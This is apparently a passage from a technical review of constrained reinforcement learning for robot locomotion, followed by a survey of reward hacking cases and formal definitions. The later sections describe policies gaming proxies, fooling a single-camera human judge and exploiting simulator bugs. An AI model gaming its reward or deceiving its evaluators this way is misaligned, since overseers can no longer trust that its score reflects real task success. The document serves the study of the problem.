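| Update | Multiplier | Best behaviour | Power | Change in multiplier |
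|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Walking | 150 W | +0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.0075 | Walking | 150 W | +0.0005 |
| 17 | 0.0080 | Standing | 20 W | −0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0072 | Walking | 150 W | +0.0005 |
| 19 | 0.0077 | Standing | 20 W | −0.0008 |
| 20 | 0.0069 | Walking | 150 W | +0.0005 |

Walking and standing earn the same when the multiplier is about 0.00754. Below that value, the robot walks and exceeds its budget, so the multiplier rises. Above it, the robot stands and the multiplier falls. The multiplier is back at 0.0080 at update 30, and the sequence repeats. The robot walks in 8 of the 13 updates in each cycle and stands in the other 5, averaging exactly 100 watts.

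The average meets the limit, but neither behaviour is what the designer wanted, and the result depends on when training stops. A smaller step size makes the multiplier's swings smaller but doesn't end them. In real training the policy changes gradually, so the flips become slower oscillations, but the cause is the same.

### The coin toss behind the theory

The theory of the Lagrangian method avoids this problem by allowing random mixtures of policies. Suppose the robot chooses at random before each episode, walking with probability 8/13 and standing otherwise. Its average power is 100 watts, which meets the limit, and its average score is 0.62. Crawling also meets the limit but scores only 0.37.

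Mixtures of behaviours matter because alternating updates reverse the original order, in which the policy is chosen before the multiplier. The best value under the reversed order is 0.62, reached at a multiplier of 0.00754. The robot can achieve this value within the limit if it may choose between behaviours at random, but if it has to pick one, it can achieve at most 0.37, and no choice of multiplier closes the gap.

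An owner is unlikely to accept a robot that walks on 62% of mornings and doesn't move on the others. A power limit enforced by a multiplier therefore doesn't recover the slow, steady walk that a weighted sum skips. A robot that can choose any speed could meet the 100-watt budget by walking at 0.65 m/s, with a score of 0.61, but no fixed weight, and so no multiplier, makes that speed the best choice.

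Changing the score to use the squared speed error fixes this. The multiplier then settles at about 0.0051, where the robot walks at 0.65 m/s and draws 100 watts. The designer gets the intended compromise without having to work out the right weight.

### A barrier at the limit

Kim and colleagues use a barrier instead of a multiplier. They add the logarithm of the remaining room under each limit to the return:

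$$J_R(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k-J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, and $t$ controls how abruptly it falls. The barrier acts like a weight of $1/\big(t\,(d_k-J_{C_k})\big)$, which grows as the cost nears its limit. With $t = 10$ and costs averaged per step, the weight on power is 0.002 points per watt when the robot is 50 watts below its limit, 0.02 at 5 watts below and 0.1 at 1 watt below.

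Because this weight depends on how much power the robot already draws, the barrier can favour a behaviour that no fixed weight favours. Of the three single behaviours, crawling scores highest. It leaves 20 watts unused and gets $0.37 + 0.1\ln 20 = 0.67$, while standing leaves 80 watts unused and gets 0.46. Walking exceeds the limit, so its logarithm is undefined. But the barrier also keeps the robot from using all the power it is allowed. If the robot can choose any speed, it settles at 0.59 m/s and 92 watts, 8 watts below the limit.

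An untrained policy usually breaks several limits, and the logarithm is undefined when it does. Kim and colleagues therefore temporarily raise each limit to the policy's current cost plus a small margin $\alpha d_k$, where $d_k$ is the final limit and $\alpha$ is 0.02. If the final limit is 100 watts, a robot that draws 150 watts starts with a limit of 152. The limit then falls with the robot's power draw until it reaches 100.

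The margin and $t$ determine whether the robot reaches that point. With $t$ at 10, the barrier's weight at the start is 0.05 points per watt, which is enough to keep pushing power down. With $t$ at 100, the weight is 0.005, and the robot would settle at 0.9 m/s and 136 watts instead.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, although their rewards and costs have different scales, so the values of $t$ are not comparable. They limited a measure of unwanted body motion to 0.35, and at their normal setting it came to 0.32. Multiplying $t$ by ten raised it to 0.45, and multiplying $\alpha$ by ten raised it to 0.44. Dividing $t$ by ten lowered it to 0.24, but the robot followed its commands less well.

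### Eleven limits on seven robots

Kim and colleagues used this method to train seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. Their reward has only three terms: the squared tracking error, squared torque and changes in the joint targets. Eleven constraints cover the other requirements. The table gives the constraint limits and the values the policy reached in simulation for Raibo, the four-legged robot on which the team developed the method.

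| Constraint | Limit | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles out of range | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Joint speeds out of range | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Joint torques out of range | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Contact other than at the feet | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Body too low or too tilted | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Feet off the stepping schedule | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Bobbing, rolling and pitching | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Foot speed during contact | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
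| Foot clearance in mid-swing | At least 7 cm | 11 cm |
| Foot height | At most 11 cm | 9 cm |
| Difference between left and right | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The first six rows are probabilities and the last five are averages. When the team doubled the reward weight on torque or smoothness, the policy improved on that term and still met every limit. In a plain weighted sum, the same change could have weakened the penalties on contact or slipping relative to the new weight.

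The team changed only one of the three reward weights, the torque weight, across the seven robots. It ranged from 0.001 for the humanoid Atlas to 0.03 for Mini-cheetah, a small four-legged robot. They also adjusted several limits. For example, the minimum foot clearance was 5 cm for the small robots and 15 cm for Atlas, and they set the range of Atlas's hips after watching videos of it walking. So some tuning remained, but foot clearance is a physical distance that a person can measure when choosing its value.

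To test how well the settings transfer, the team trained ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy as Raibo, using the settings tuned for Raibo with only an automatic correction for mass. ANYmal C tracked its commands about as well as Raibo when trained with constraints, but when trained with a conventional 12-term reward, it tracked them poorly and held its joints far from their usual positions. The penalty that had prevented this on Raibo was too small relative to the other terms on the heavier robot.

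On Raibo, the tracking error was 0.36 with the conventional reward and 0.50 with constraints. The shape of the tracking term caused the difference, rather than the constraints. When Kim and colleagues replaced the squared error with a bounded score, the error with constraints fell to 0.37, while the torque measure rose from 24.8 to 29.5.

They also compared how much tuning each method needed, starting from a simple reward that made a simulated robot slip, bump its body and move without the desired trot. Fixing these faults with penalties took nine rounds of training, because each new penalty was too small at first and one was then raised too far. Constraints took three rounds, one for each fault. The final speed reward was 0.92 with constraints and 0.87 with penalties. Better starting guesses would have shortened the penalty tuning, though, since the weight for body contact started at 1 and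 needed to be 10,000.

The team ran policies on physical Raibo and Mini-cheetah robots. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data, Raibo's joint angles, speeds and torques were out of range at rates of 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2%, below the allowed 2.5%. The team verified only these three of the eleven limits on hardware, because the robot's sensors could not measure the others directly.

### An energy limit on a small humanoid

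Kim and colleagues left torque in the reward, but *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns energy into a constraint for BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid. At a commanded speed of 0.1 m/s, its leg motors may do up to 60 joules of mechanical work in a 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. A second limit keeps the gait symmetrical. Swapping the left and right sensor readings should also swap the policy's joint targets.

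The team compared four ways of enforcing the two limits, with ten training runs for each:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier for each limit | Reached 60 joules and stayed upright |
| Linear penalty | Penalises the excess at a fixed rate, and nothing below the limit | Met both limits, but more slowly |
| Barrier | Adds a logarithm with a fixed strength | Exceeded 60 joules at one strength, and had shorter episodes at ten times that strength |
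| Switching | Trains on the reward alone while all limits hold, and otherwise on a broken one | Met the limits, but converged unstably |

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, got better results from a barrier than from a linear penalty. But their barrier included the moving limit, which the formula in *ECO* lacks, and their comparison used a four-legged robot, so the two studies don't settle which method is best. The multiplier update for the Lagrangian method in *ECO* probably has a misprinted sign, because it lowers the multiplier when the robot uses too much energy. Anyone copying the method should check it.

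For their main comparison, Huang and colleagues used a model-predictive controller and a policy trained in the usual way with a fixed energy penalty. The table shows mechanical power in watts, averaged over ten 10-second runs.

| Test | Model-predictive control | Fixed penalty | Energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, told to walk at 0.1 m/s | 9.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Simulation, told to walk at 0.2 m/s | 10.9 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
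| Physical robot, about 0.12 m/s | 9.1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The abstract's claim of a significant reduction in energy use holds in every row, but the size of the reduction varies. The paper's headline figures, 6 times less energy than model-predictive control and 2.3 times less than the fixed penalty, come from a graph of single runs. The hardware averages are 5.2 and 2.2 times less. In simulation, the reduction is 3.1 to 3.9 times against model-predictive control and, across three simulators, 1.3 to 1.8 times against the fixed penalty.

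The advantage over the fixed penalty was larger on the physical robot than in simulation, which is odd because the saving on Magnecko, the four-legged robot tested by Arm and colleagues, shrank between simulation and hardware. Huang and colleagues selected hardware runs with similar speeds from a larger set, and power varied widely within each method, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. The direction of the result is convincing, but the factor of 2.2 is less certain.

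The model-predictive controller is a weak baseline for energy. It carried BRUCE's body 3 cm lower than the constrained policy did, with the knees bent more, which requires more torque. In simulation, it also reached only 0.15 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.2 m/s.

The fixed penalty is a better test, and the team tried to make it work by training with nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. The smaller weights saved too little energy, and the larger ones made the robot fall. But the team also tried five energy limits, from 20 to 100 joules, before settling on 60. The constraint therefore replaced a search over weights with a search over limits in joules, which are easier to interpret.

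The constraint may also have succeeded because its multiplier starts at zero and rises during training, so the robot can learn to walk before energy use is penalized heavily. Hwangbo and colleagues got a similar effect by raising penalty weights on a preset schedule. *ECO* does not include a baseline with such a schedule, so it is unclear whether the limit itself helped or only the gradual start.

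Training got worse when the team also constrained foot clearance, foot slip and self-collision. BRUCE's episodes became much shorter, and none of the three methods tested met the self-collision limit. The policy trained with two constraints had already reached the new limits, so a policy close to meeting all five existed, but the algorithms failed to find it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid's small feet leave few stable ways to move, but Kim and colleagues had trained a simulated Atlas under 11 limits. The design of the costs or the information available to the cost-predicting network may matter as much as the number of legs.

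### Losing future reward at each violation

A simpler method leaves out multipliers and barriers. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) treats each violation as a chance that the episode ends there. It needs only small changes to a standard training program, and its authors used it to train a four-legged robot called Solo-12 to cross difficult terrain. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, use the same method and give the probability as

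$$\delta_t=\max_i\ p_i\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,c_i)}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i$ is the highest probability allowed. Kordos and colleagues set $p_i$ to 0.25 for each operating limit. Training multiplies the reward for that step, and all later reward, by $1-\delta_t$. This changes only the calculation of the return, so the simulated robot keeps walking.

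Suppose the 15 kg robot has a torque limit of 20 newton-metres and uses 24, when the largest recent excess was about 8. The probability is $0.25\times 4/8$, or 0.125. If the expected future reward is 4 points, the robot loses half a point. If it exceeds the limit by the same amount for ten steps, it loses 74% of the reward that follows.

The loss grows as the policy improves, because a better policy has more reward to lose. It also grows as violations become smaller. Once the largest recent excess has fallen to 4 newton-metres, the same torque of 24 raises the probability to 0.25. The designer therefore doesn't need a separate penalty weight for each limit. But the method shares a weakness with terminating an episode when the robot falls. If expected future reward is negative, breaking a limit raises the robot's return.

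Kordos and colleagues used terminations to enforce five operating limits on a simulated Go2: torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes in the policy's output and body tilt. Energy stayed in the reward as a weighted penalty on mechanical power. They trained the version with limits as penalties 3 times and every other version 12 times. The violation rate is the share of steps that broke a limit, measured for the limit and joint with the most violations.

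| Training set-up | Violation rate | Cost of transport | Terrain level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits as terminations, energy penalty | 0.50% | 0.28 | 3.11 |
| Limits as penalties, energy penalty | 1.9% | 0.34 | 3.01 |
| No limits, energy penalty | 53.4% | 1.53 | 2.5 |
| Limits as terminations, no energy penalty | 0.86% | 1.18 | 3.72 |
| Limits and gait rules as terminations, energy penalty | 0.9% | 0.43 | 2.65 |
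| Conventional reward | 13.3% | 0.64 | 3.0 |

With no limits enforced, the robot exceeded one of them more than half the time, so it clearly needed some form of constraint. The advantage of terminations over penalties is less certain, because the penalties used a single weight for all five limits. As a result, 1 newton-metre of excess torque reduced the reward as much as 1 radian per second squared of excess acceleration. The team tried three values of that weight, and only one gave a stable trot. Separate weights might have narrowed the difference between the two methods.

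The conventional reward is also at a disadvantage in the violation column, because its policy was never trained to meet these particular limits. Cost of transport, which was higher with the conventional reward, is a fairer comparison, although that reward did not penalize mechanical power either.

The row with gait rules is relevant to deciding what to constrain. Kim and colleagues put the stepping schedule and foot clearance among their constraints. When Kordos and colleagues added limits on how long feet stay in the air and how many touch the ground, the cost of transport rose by half and the robot could not master terrain as difficult as before. Unlike a torque limit, which rules out behaviour that damages the motors, a gait rule also rules out gaits that might be better, so a designer needs a reason to require a particular gait.

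### A task made entirely of constraints

The multipliers balance the costs against each other, so a designer can try leaving out the reward. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues did this in *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) for Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs that has to stand up from an arbitrary pose. They set the reward to zero and required each hip to be within 0.001 radians of its target, and each knee within 0.001 m, at the end of the episode. Further constraints covered falling, contact between the body and the floor, fast leg swings and a tilted final pose.

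The Lagrange multipliers were then the only weights. The multiplier for falling levelled off early, once the robot had learned not to fall. The multiplier for tilt rose until the robot finished level, then declined, which gave the remaining faults more influence. The physical robot stood up from all 19 starting poses, including nine that the team had chosen to be harder than those in simulation.

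Five hand-written rewards failed on the same task in simulation. Ishihara and colleagues had tuned them only a little, and do not claim that every reward would fail. Two other constrained methods, a different Lagrangian algorithm and *CaT*, also failed. Both failed again on a simulated pendulum when its constraint applied only at the final step. This is unsurprising for *CaT*, because terminating at the last step takes away no later reward.

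Three of the constraints set the allowed probability to zero. The multiplier on such a constraint can increase, but nothing lowers it, because the probability of a violation can't go below zero. The multiplier may therefore end up larger than necessary. In simulation, the robot's body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time.

Constraints alone also don't reward the robot for improving once it meets them. If the 15 kg robot had to stay under 100 watts and within 0.5 m/s of a 1 m/s command, it could use 99 watts when 80 would be enough. Ishihara and colleagues recommend adding a reward for tasks that involve maximizing something, such as walking speed.

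### Changing the weights before the robot reaches a limit

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the policy has broken a limit. In the walking example, the robot exceeded its budget for 16 updates before the multiplier was high enough to change its behaviour. These violations are harmless in simulation, but a heavy robot learning in the real world could fall during those updates.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, calculate the weights directly from how close the robot is to each limit. If $\tilde R_i$ is a cautious estimate of cost $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its limit, they compute

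$$\Delta=\min\Big(1,\ \sum_i(\tilde R_i/\tau_i)^2\Big)$$

The speed reward gets a weight of $1-\Delta$, and the penalties share $\Delta$ in proportion to their squared ratios. Suppose the limits on roll and pitch are 0.2 radians each, and the robot's estimated roll is 0.1 and its pitch 0.05. The squared ratios are 0.25 and 0.0625, so speed gets a weight of 0.69, roll 0.25 and pitch 0.06. If the roll reaches 0.2, speed gets no weight and training works only on reducing the tilt. The weights change between time steps, so the penalty can be strong at the point in the stride where the robot tips and almost zero elsewhere.

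The rule was tested on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg four-legged robot. During training, the robot broke the tilt limits once in 50,000 steps under the new rule, 3 times in 25,000 steps under a well-chosen fixed penalty, and never in 25,000 steps under the switching method. The main difference was in speed, as the robot reached 0.6 m/s under the new rule and about 0.3 m/s under the other two. The paper describes this as a 50% increase, but 0.6 m/s is about double 0.3 m/s.

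A physical B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of about an hour each, without falling, and reached 0.3 m/s. Slack ropes on a wheeled frame were in place to catch any fall. The rule suits tilt because the robot can walk well with almost none. It suits power less well because walking always uses some. A robot drawing 80 watts under a 100-watt limit would already have a $\Delta$ of 0.64, leaving the speed reward with 36% of its weight even though the robot is within the limit. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong got good results with a torque penalty on a simulated one-legged hopper, but they could not rule out falls there.

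### Impossible limits and single violations

Some limits follow from the hardware, such as a motor's maximum torque or a battery's capacity, but others have no natural value. Kim and colleagues chose their limits on body motion and foot slip by looking at training logs, much as a designer would choose a weight.

A set of limits can also be impossible to meet. Suppose the designer requires the 15 kg robot to stay within 0.1 m/s of a 1 m/s command while using at most 100 watts on average. Walking at 0.9 m/s takes 135 watts, so no policy that holds a steady speed can meet both limits. At 0.8 m/s, the robot breaks both limits and both multipliers rise. They can keep rising throughout training, and the robot's behaviour then depends on their ratio, which the designer did not choose. A multiplier that never levels off is a warning that the limits may be impossible to meet, although the algorithm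 may also have failed to find a policy that meets them.

Meeting a limit in simulation doesn't guarantee meeting it on hardware. In the experiments by Kordos and colleagues, the policy with limits but no energy penalty broke the limits in 0.86% of steps in simulation, but in 14% and 16% of steps on two obstacle courses with a physical Go2. The policy that also had an energy penalty broke them in about 1% of steps on the same courses. The first policy used a bounding gait and spent about a quarter of the time with no foot on the ground, which made it more sensitive to small timing errors.

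A limit on an expectation permits individual violations even when it holds exactly. If the robot strikes someone with 1,000 newtons for one step in a 20-second episode of 1,000 steps, the average force is only 1 newton. The blow would also be allowed under a 2.5% limit on the probability of excessive force, because it takes up only 0.1% of the steps. The designer can instead count each episode as 1 if it contains any dangerous blow and 0 otherwise, and limit the average to 1 in 10,000.

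That limit is hard to train with because a robot that barely meets it would have such an accident in only about one in a hundred updates. The multiplier would fall slowly between accidents and jump after each one.

Kordos and colleagues state that terminations reduce violations but give no formal guarantee while the robot is running. If even one violation is unacceptable, a mechanism separate from the reward and the constraint has to prevent it on the robot. This is easy for torque, because the joint controller can cap every command before it reaches the motor, but no such cap exists for falls.

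## How robots have exploited badly specified rewards

A constraint limits only what its designer chose to measure, so a policy can stay within every limit and earn a high reward without doing the task. This is called reward hacking or specification gaming. Examples include the bicycle that rode in circles and the robot that falls on purpose to stop losing points.

How to fix an exploited reward depends largely on what allowed the exploit. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate flawed scores from flawed environments, though they call the boundary fuzzy. A flawed score needs a different reward, while a flawed environment needs a bug fixed or a rule added. For robots, it is more useful to divide both categories further. A reward can measure the wrong quantity or rely on a judge who makes mistakes, and an environment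 can lack a rule or have incorrect physics.

### A measure that misses the goal

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for success alone, so they added rewards for intermediate steps, such as grasping the brick. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, because it could only be there if the arm was holding it. In one version, they calculated this reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned it by flipping the brick over.

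*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside. Flipping the brick upside down raised its underside from table level to the brick's full height, and was much easier than gripping and lifting it.

Popov and colleagues mention the flip only in passing and do not say how they fixed it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller specification would also require the top of the brick to be above its underside, and the underside to line up with the top of the other brick. Without the second condition, the arm could earn the reward by holding the brick in mid-air. Popov and colleagues' finished policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

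In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on reaching a target. He expected them to walk or crawl, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that reached the target by falling over. The fix was to start taller creatures farther away.

The difference in performance between two policies can also be a bad measure. Dennis and colleagues (2020) wanted a program to generate useful training conditions that were hard for one policy but manageable for another, so they scored it by how much better the second policy did. In a robotics task where the program could change the resistance of the joints, it apparently learned to detect which policy was in control and increased the resistance more for the first. This raised the program's score, but the conditions were no longer a fair test of either policy. Dharna and colleagues report that training failed in this task and that the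 team never fully established how the program told the policies apart.

### A judge with one camera

In one experiment, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human preferences to train a simulated hand to grasp an object. The people comparing clips of the hand saw the scene from a single camera, and the policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

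A single image shows the direction of an object but gives few clues to its distance. A clip with the robot's hand in front of the object therefore looked closer to success than a clip in which the hand narrowly missed it. People chose the first clip, the reward network learned to score that view highly, and training moved the hand there more often, even though the policy needed no concept of a person watching.

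The team added visual cues to help evaluators judge depth, rather than changing the reward formula. A second camera should have a similar effect. Krakovna and colleagues point out that more feedback can also correct a learned reward after a policy has begun to exploit it. This works only if the people giving the feedback can see what is wrong.

The problem remains when a vision-language model replaces the person. RoboReward-8B accepted every failed kitchen attempt, so a policy trained on its outputs could earn full reward there without completing any of the tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that deals mainly with language models, lists camera-angle exploits among the typical patterns. It classes them as exploits of the environment rather than of the judge, since the policy changes what the judge sees.

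### A rule that nobody wrote down

In a common simulated benchmark, a humanoid has to move forward as fast as possible, and the episode ends if its torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the height rule to see what would happen. They were looking for many different gaits, described by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that at least one foot would have to touch the ground at some point.

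The humanoid immediately fell over and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground. The altered task did not require it to stay upright. Restoring the height rule would end the episode as soon as the humanoid fell.

This case is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it first appears. According to Dharna and colleagues, the search rewarded the humanoid for movements it had never made before, rather than for walking well. Sliding on the hips was new, so the search worked roughly as intended. The experiment shows which behaviours the height rule had been excluding, but not that a humanoid rewarded only for speed would have slid.

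A similar search, by Cully and colleagues (2015), produced a six-legged robot that turned upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues do not say whether this happened in simulation. Ending the episode when the robot tilts too far would prevent this behavior, as would a large penalty for contact between its body and the ground.

Simulated figures playing hide-and-seek exploited a simpler omission. Baker and colleagues (2020) rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for finding them, and gave the hiders a head start. The first version of the playground had no edge, so the hiders ran away from the seekers forever, holding a movable wall behind them to block the view. The researchers fixed this by adding walls around the playground and a penalty for leaving it. People playing hide-and-seek already know not to leave the play area, so a designer,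 or a language model that writes the reward, can easily forget to include that rule.

### Physics that exists only in the simulator

The seekers in the same experiment later learned to surf on a box. They moved it next to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed the ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter, where they could see over the walls.

Figures could surf on boxes because the simulator let them apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground. A real robot standing on a box has to push backwards on the box to move itself forwards, so the two forces cancel and the robot and box stay where they are. In the simulator, a figure could move forwards without pushing back on the box, and it carried the box along. The hiders exploited a different fault: by pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle, they could force it through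 the wall and out of the game.

The reward in this case was correct, since the seekers did find the hiders. The fix therefore belongs in the simulator, which could, for example, let a figure push only while it touches the ground.

Simulated walkers have exploited similar faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe one that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a two-legged runner, Half-Cheetah, that learned to cartwheel and exceeded all earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

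A physical robot can't repeat any of these tricks, so a policy that depends entirely on one will fail as soon as it runs on hardware. Partial dependence is harder to notice. For example, the joint-target policies of Bellegarda and Ijspeert earned good returns with gaits that relied on quirks of the simulator. Varying friction and mass between copies of the simulation reduces this risk, but it doesn't help with a fault that every copy shares, such as one that lets the robot generate force without a foothold.

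Some simulators are neural networks trained to predict what happens next. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy inside such a model of the video game *Doom*, where it had to avoid fireballs. The policy found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, which doesn't work in the real game. The learned model was wrong about situations that were rare in its training data, and the policy earned a high score by learning to reach those situations. Training a robot in a learned simulator carries the same risk.

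### The right terms with the wrong weights

A reward can also contain the right terms in the wrong proportions, but few documented robot cases have this cause alone. In the clearest case, another arm from the experiments of Popov and colleagues picked up the brick but did not stack it, because letting go ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 time steps left. Holding on earns 0.25 points per step, or 25 points in total. If the arm lets go, it earns nothing for perhaps 10 steps while the brick settles, then 1 point per step for the remaining 90 if the brick stays in place, or nothing more if it falls off. Ignoring discounting, letting go is worthwhile only if the brick stays in place at least 28% of the time. An arm that succeeds less often early in training earns more by holding on, so it never gets the practice it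 needs.

A stacking reward of 10 points would lower the break-even point to about 3%. Popov and colleagues instead solved the problem with a final reward that gave between 0.25 and 0.5 points for holding the brick, depending on how close it was to its target position. This made holding on more rewarding, but presumably it also brought the brick to a position from which a release usually succeeded.

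The simulated dog that crawled when its reward heavily penalized torque is a similar case. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends partly on how the term is defined. The dog saved energy, as its designers wanted, but it gave up more speed to do so than they wanted.

### Cases on hardware

Nearly all of these cases happened in simulation. One exception, from 2004, is a small robot built from Lego Mindstorms parts that had to follow a marked path. It earned reward for staying on the path and could drive forward, turn left or turn right. Its designers expected it to drive forward because it had no reverse action, but it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of moves. It learned to avoid the harder bends by driving back and forth along the straight first part of the path. Its sensors were too limited for a reward based on its position, so its designers added a reward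 for the action of driving forward.

Physical hardware also offers more ways to exploit a reward than a simulator does. Bird and Layzell (2002) used artificial evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They scored each circuit on a 2-millisecond sample, long enough for 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly without generating the signal. It had become a radio receiver, with tracks on the circuit board as its antenna, and was amplifying nearby computers' emissions, which happened to be stable for 2 milliseconds. A robot that learns on hardware is just as exposed to influences that its designer never considered.

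Published reports from 2025 and 2026 of such accidents on physical robots, or with learned reward models for robots, are hard to find, but that doesn't mean the accidents are rare. Most walking policies train in simulation, where designers can see an odd gait and change the reward before running the policy on hardware, and few people write papers about rewards they discarded. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 had never been formally documented. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic judges for robots, also reports that the evidence that a learned reward model resists exploitation comes from the people who built it.

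Other recent work plants the loophole deliberately. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) imitates a faulty motion sensor on a simulated legged robot. When the body moves fast enough and the total contact force exceeds 400, the reward increases by ten times that force, which adds more than 4,000 points. In a second task, an arm can collect false reward by staying in one small region. Random movements rarely revealed this loophole, but a standard training algorithm found it consistently once a target happened to fall inside the region. Because the designers chose how easy the loophole was to find, an experiment like this shows only that training will use a loophole it finds.

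The anecdotes don't show how often robots exploit badly specified rewards. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases by 2020, from robots, games and other systems. That would be 6% of the reward functions tried by then if there were 1,000 of them, but only 0.06% if there were 100,000, and nobody has counted. Collectors also prefer surprising cases. Knox and colleagues found flaws in rewards for self-driving cars, but these don't give a rate of exploitation either, because a flaw becomes an exploit only if the system discovers it during training.

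### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and define when exploitation is possible at all. They compare two reward functions, the proxy used in training and the true reward, which captures what people want. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

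$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the training reward but makes the result worse.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy reward gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 point under both rewards. A policy that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy, though it is worth 2 points to the owner. The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

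If the proxy also gives 1 point for the bedroom, the conflict disappears because, for any two sets of rooms, the one with the higher proxy reward is at least as good for the owner. Leaving out the kitchen is harmless because the kitchen is worth no more than any room the proxy counts. If the owner valued the kitchen at 3 points, the pair would become hackable again.

Even the harmless proxy fails once the robot is allowed to choose at random. For example, one policy might always clean the attic and the bedroom, while another cleans the whole house with probability 5/6 and otherwise does nothing.

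| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Whole house 5 times in 6 | 1.67 | 2.5 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner, on average, prefers the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, any pair of rewards can be hacked in this way unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Considering only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove the problem.

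A useful unhackable proxy exists when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem and proves a similar impossibility result for learned simulators, but finds no matching guarantee for finite lists.

The impossibility result is less alarming for a robot designer than it sounds. A reward counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

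*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to everyday use. It starts with a base policy, such as a robot's existing controller, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. Suppose the 15 kg robot's old controller completes its 20 m course in 90% of trials. A new policy that earns more training reward but completes the course in only 70% of trials is reward hacking. A policy that completes it in 95% is not, even if some policy with a lower training reward would have completed it in 98%.

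*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also treats this as the less strict definition. Under it, however, whether a behavior counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of base policy. An arm that flips a brick instead of stacking it does no worse than an untrained arm, which never stacks one, so it would not count as reward hacking. It would count if the base policy were an arm that sometimes stacks the brick.

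### More capable policies

Neither definition predicts which rewards policies will exploit during training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by writing nine flawed proxy rewards and measuring the true reward as policies became more capable. Their environments were simulated road traffic, the response to an epidemic, an Atari game and insulin dosing, none of which involves a robot. The main experiment varied the size of the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

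| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aims, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different quantities for the same aims | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was a short average journey time, but the policy was rewarded for high average speed. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the waiting car never finished its journey. The change was hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

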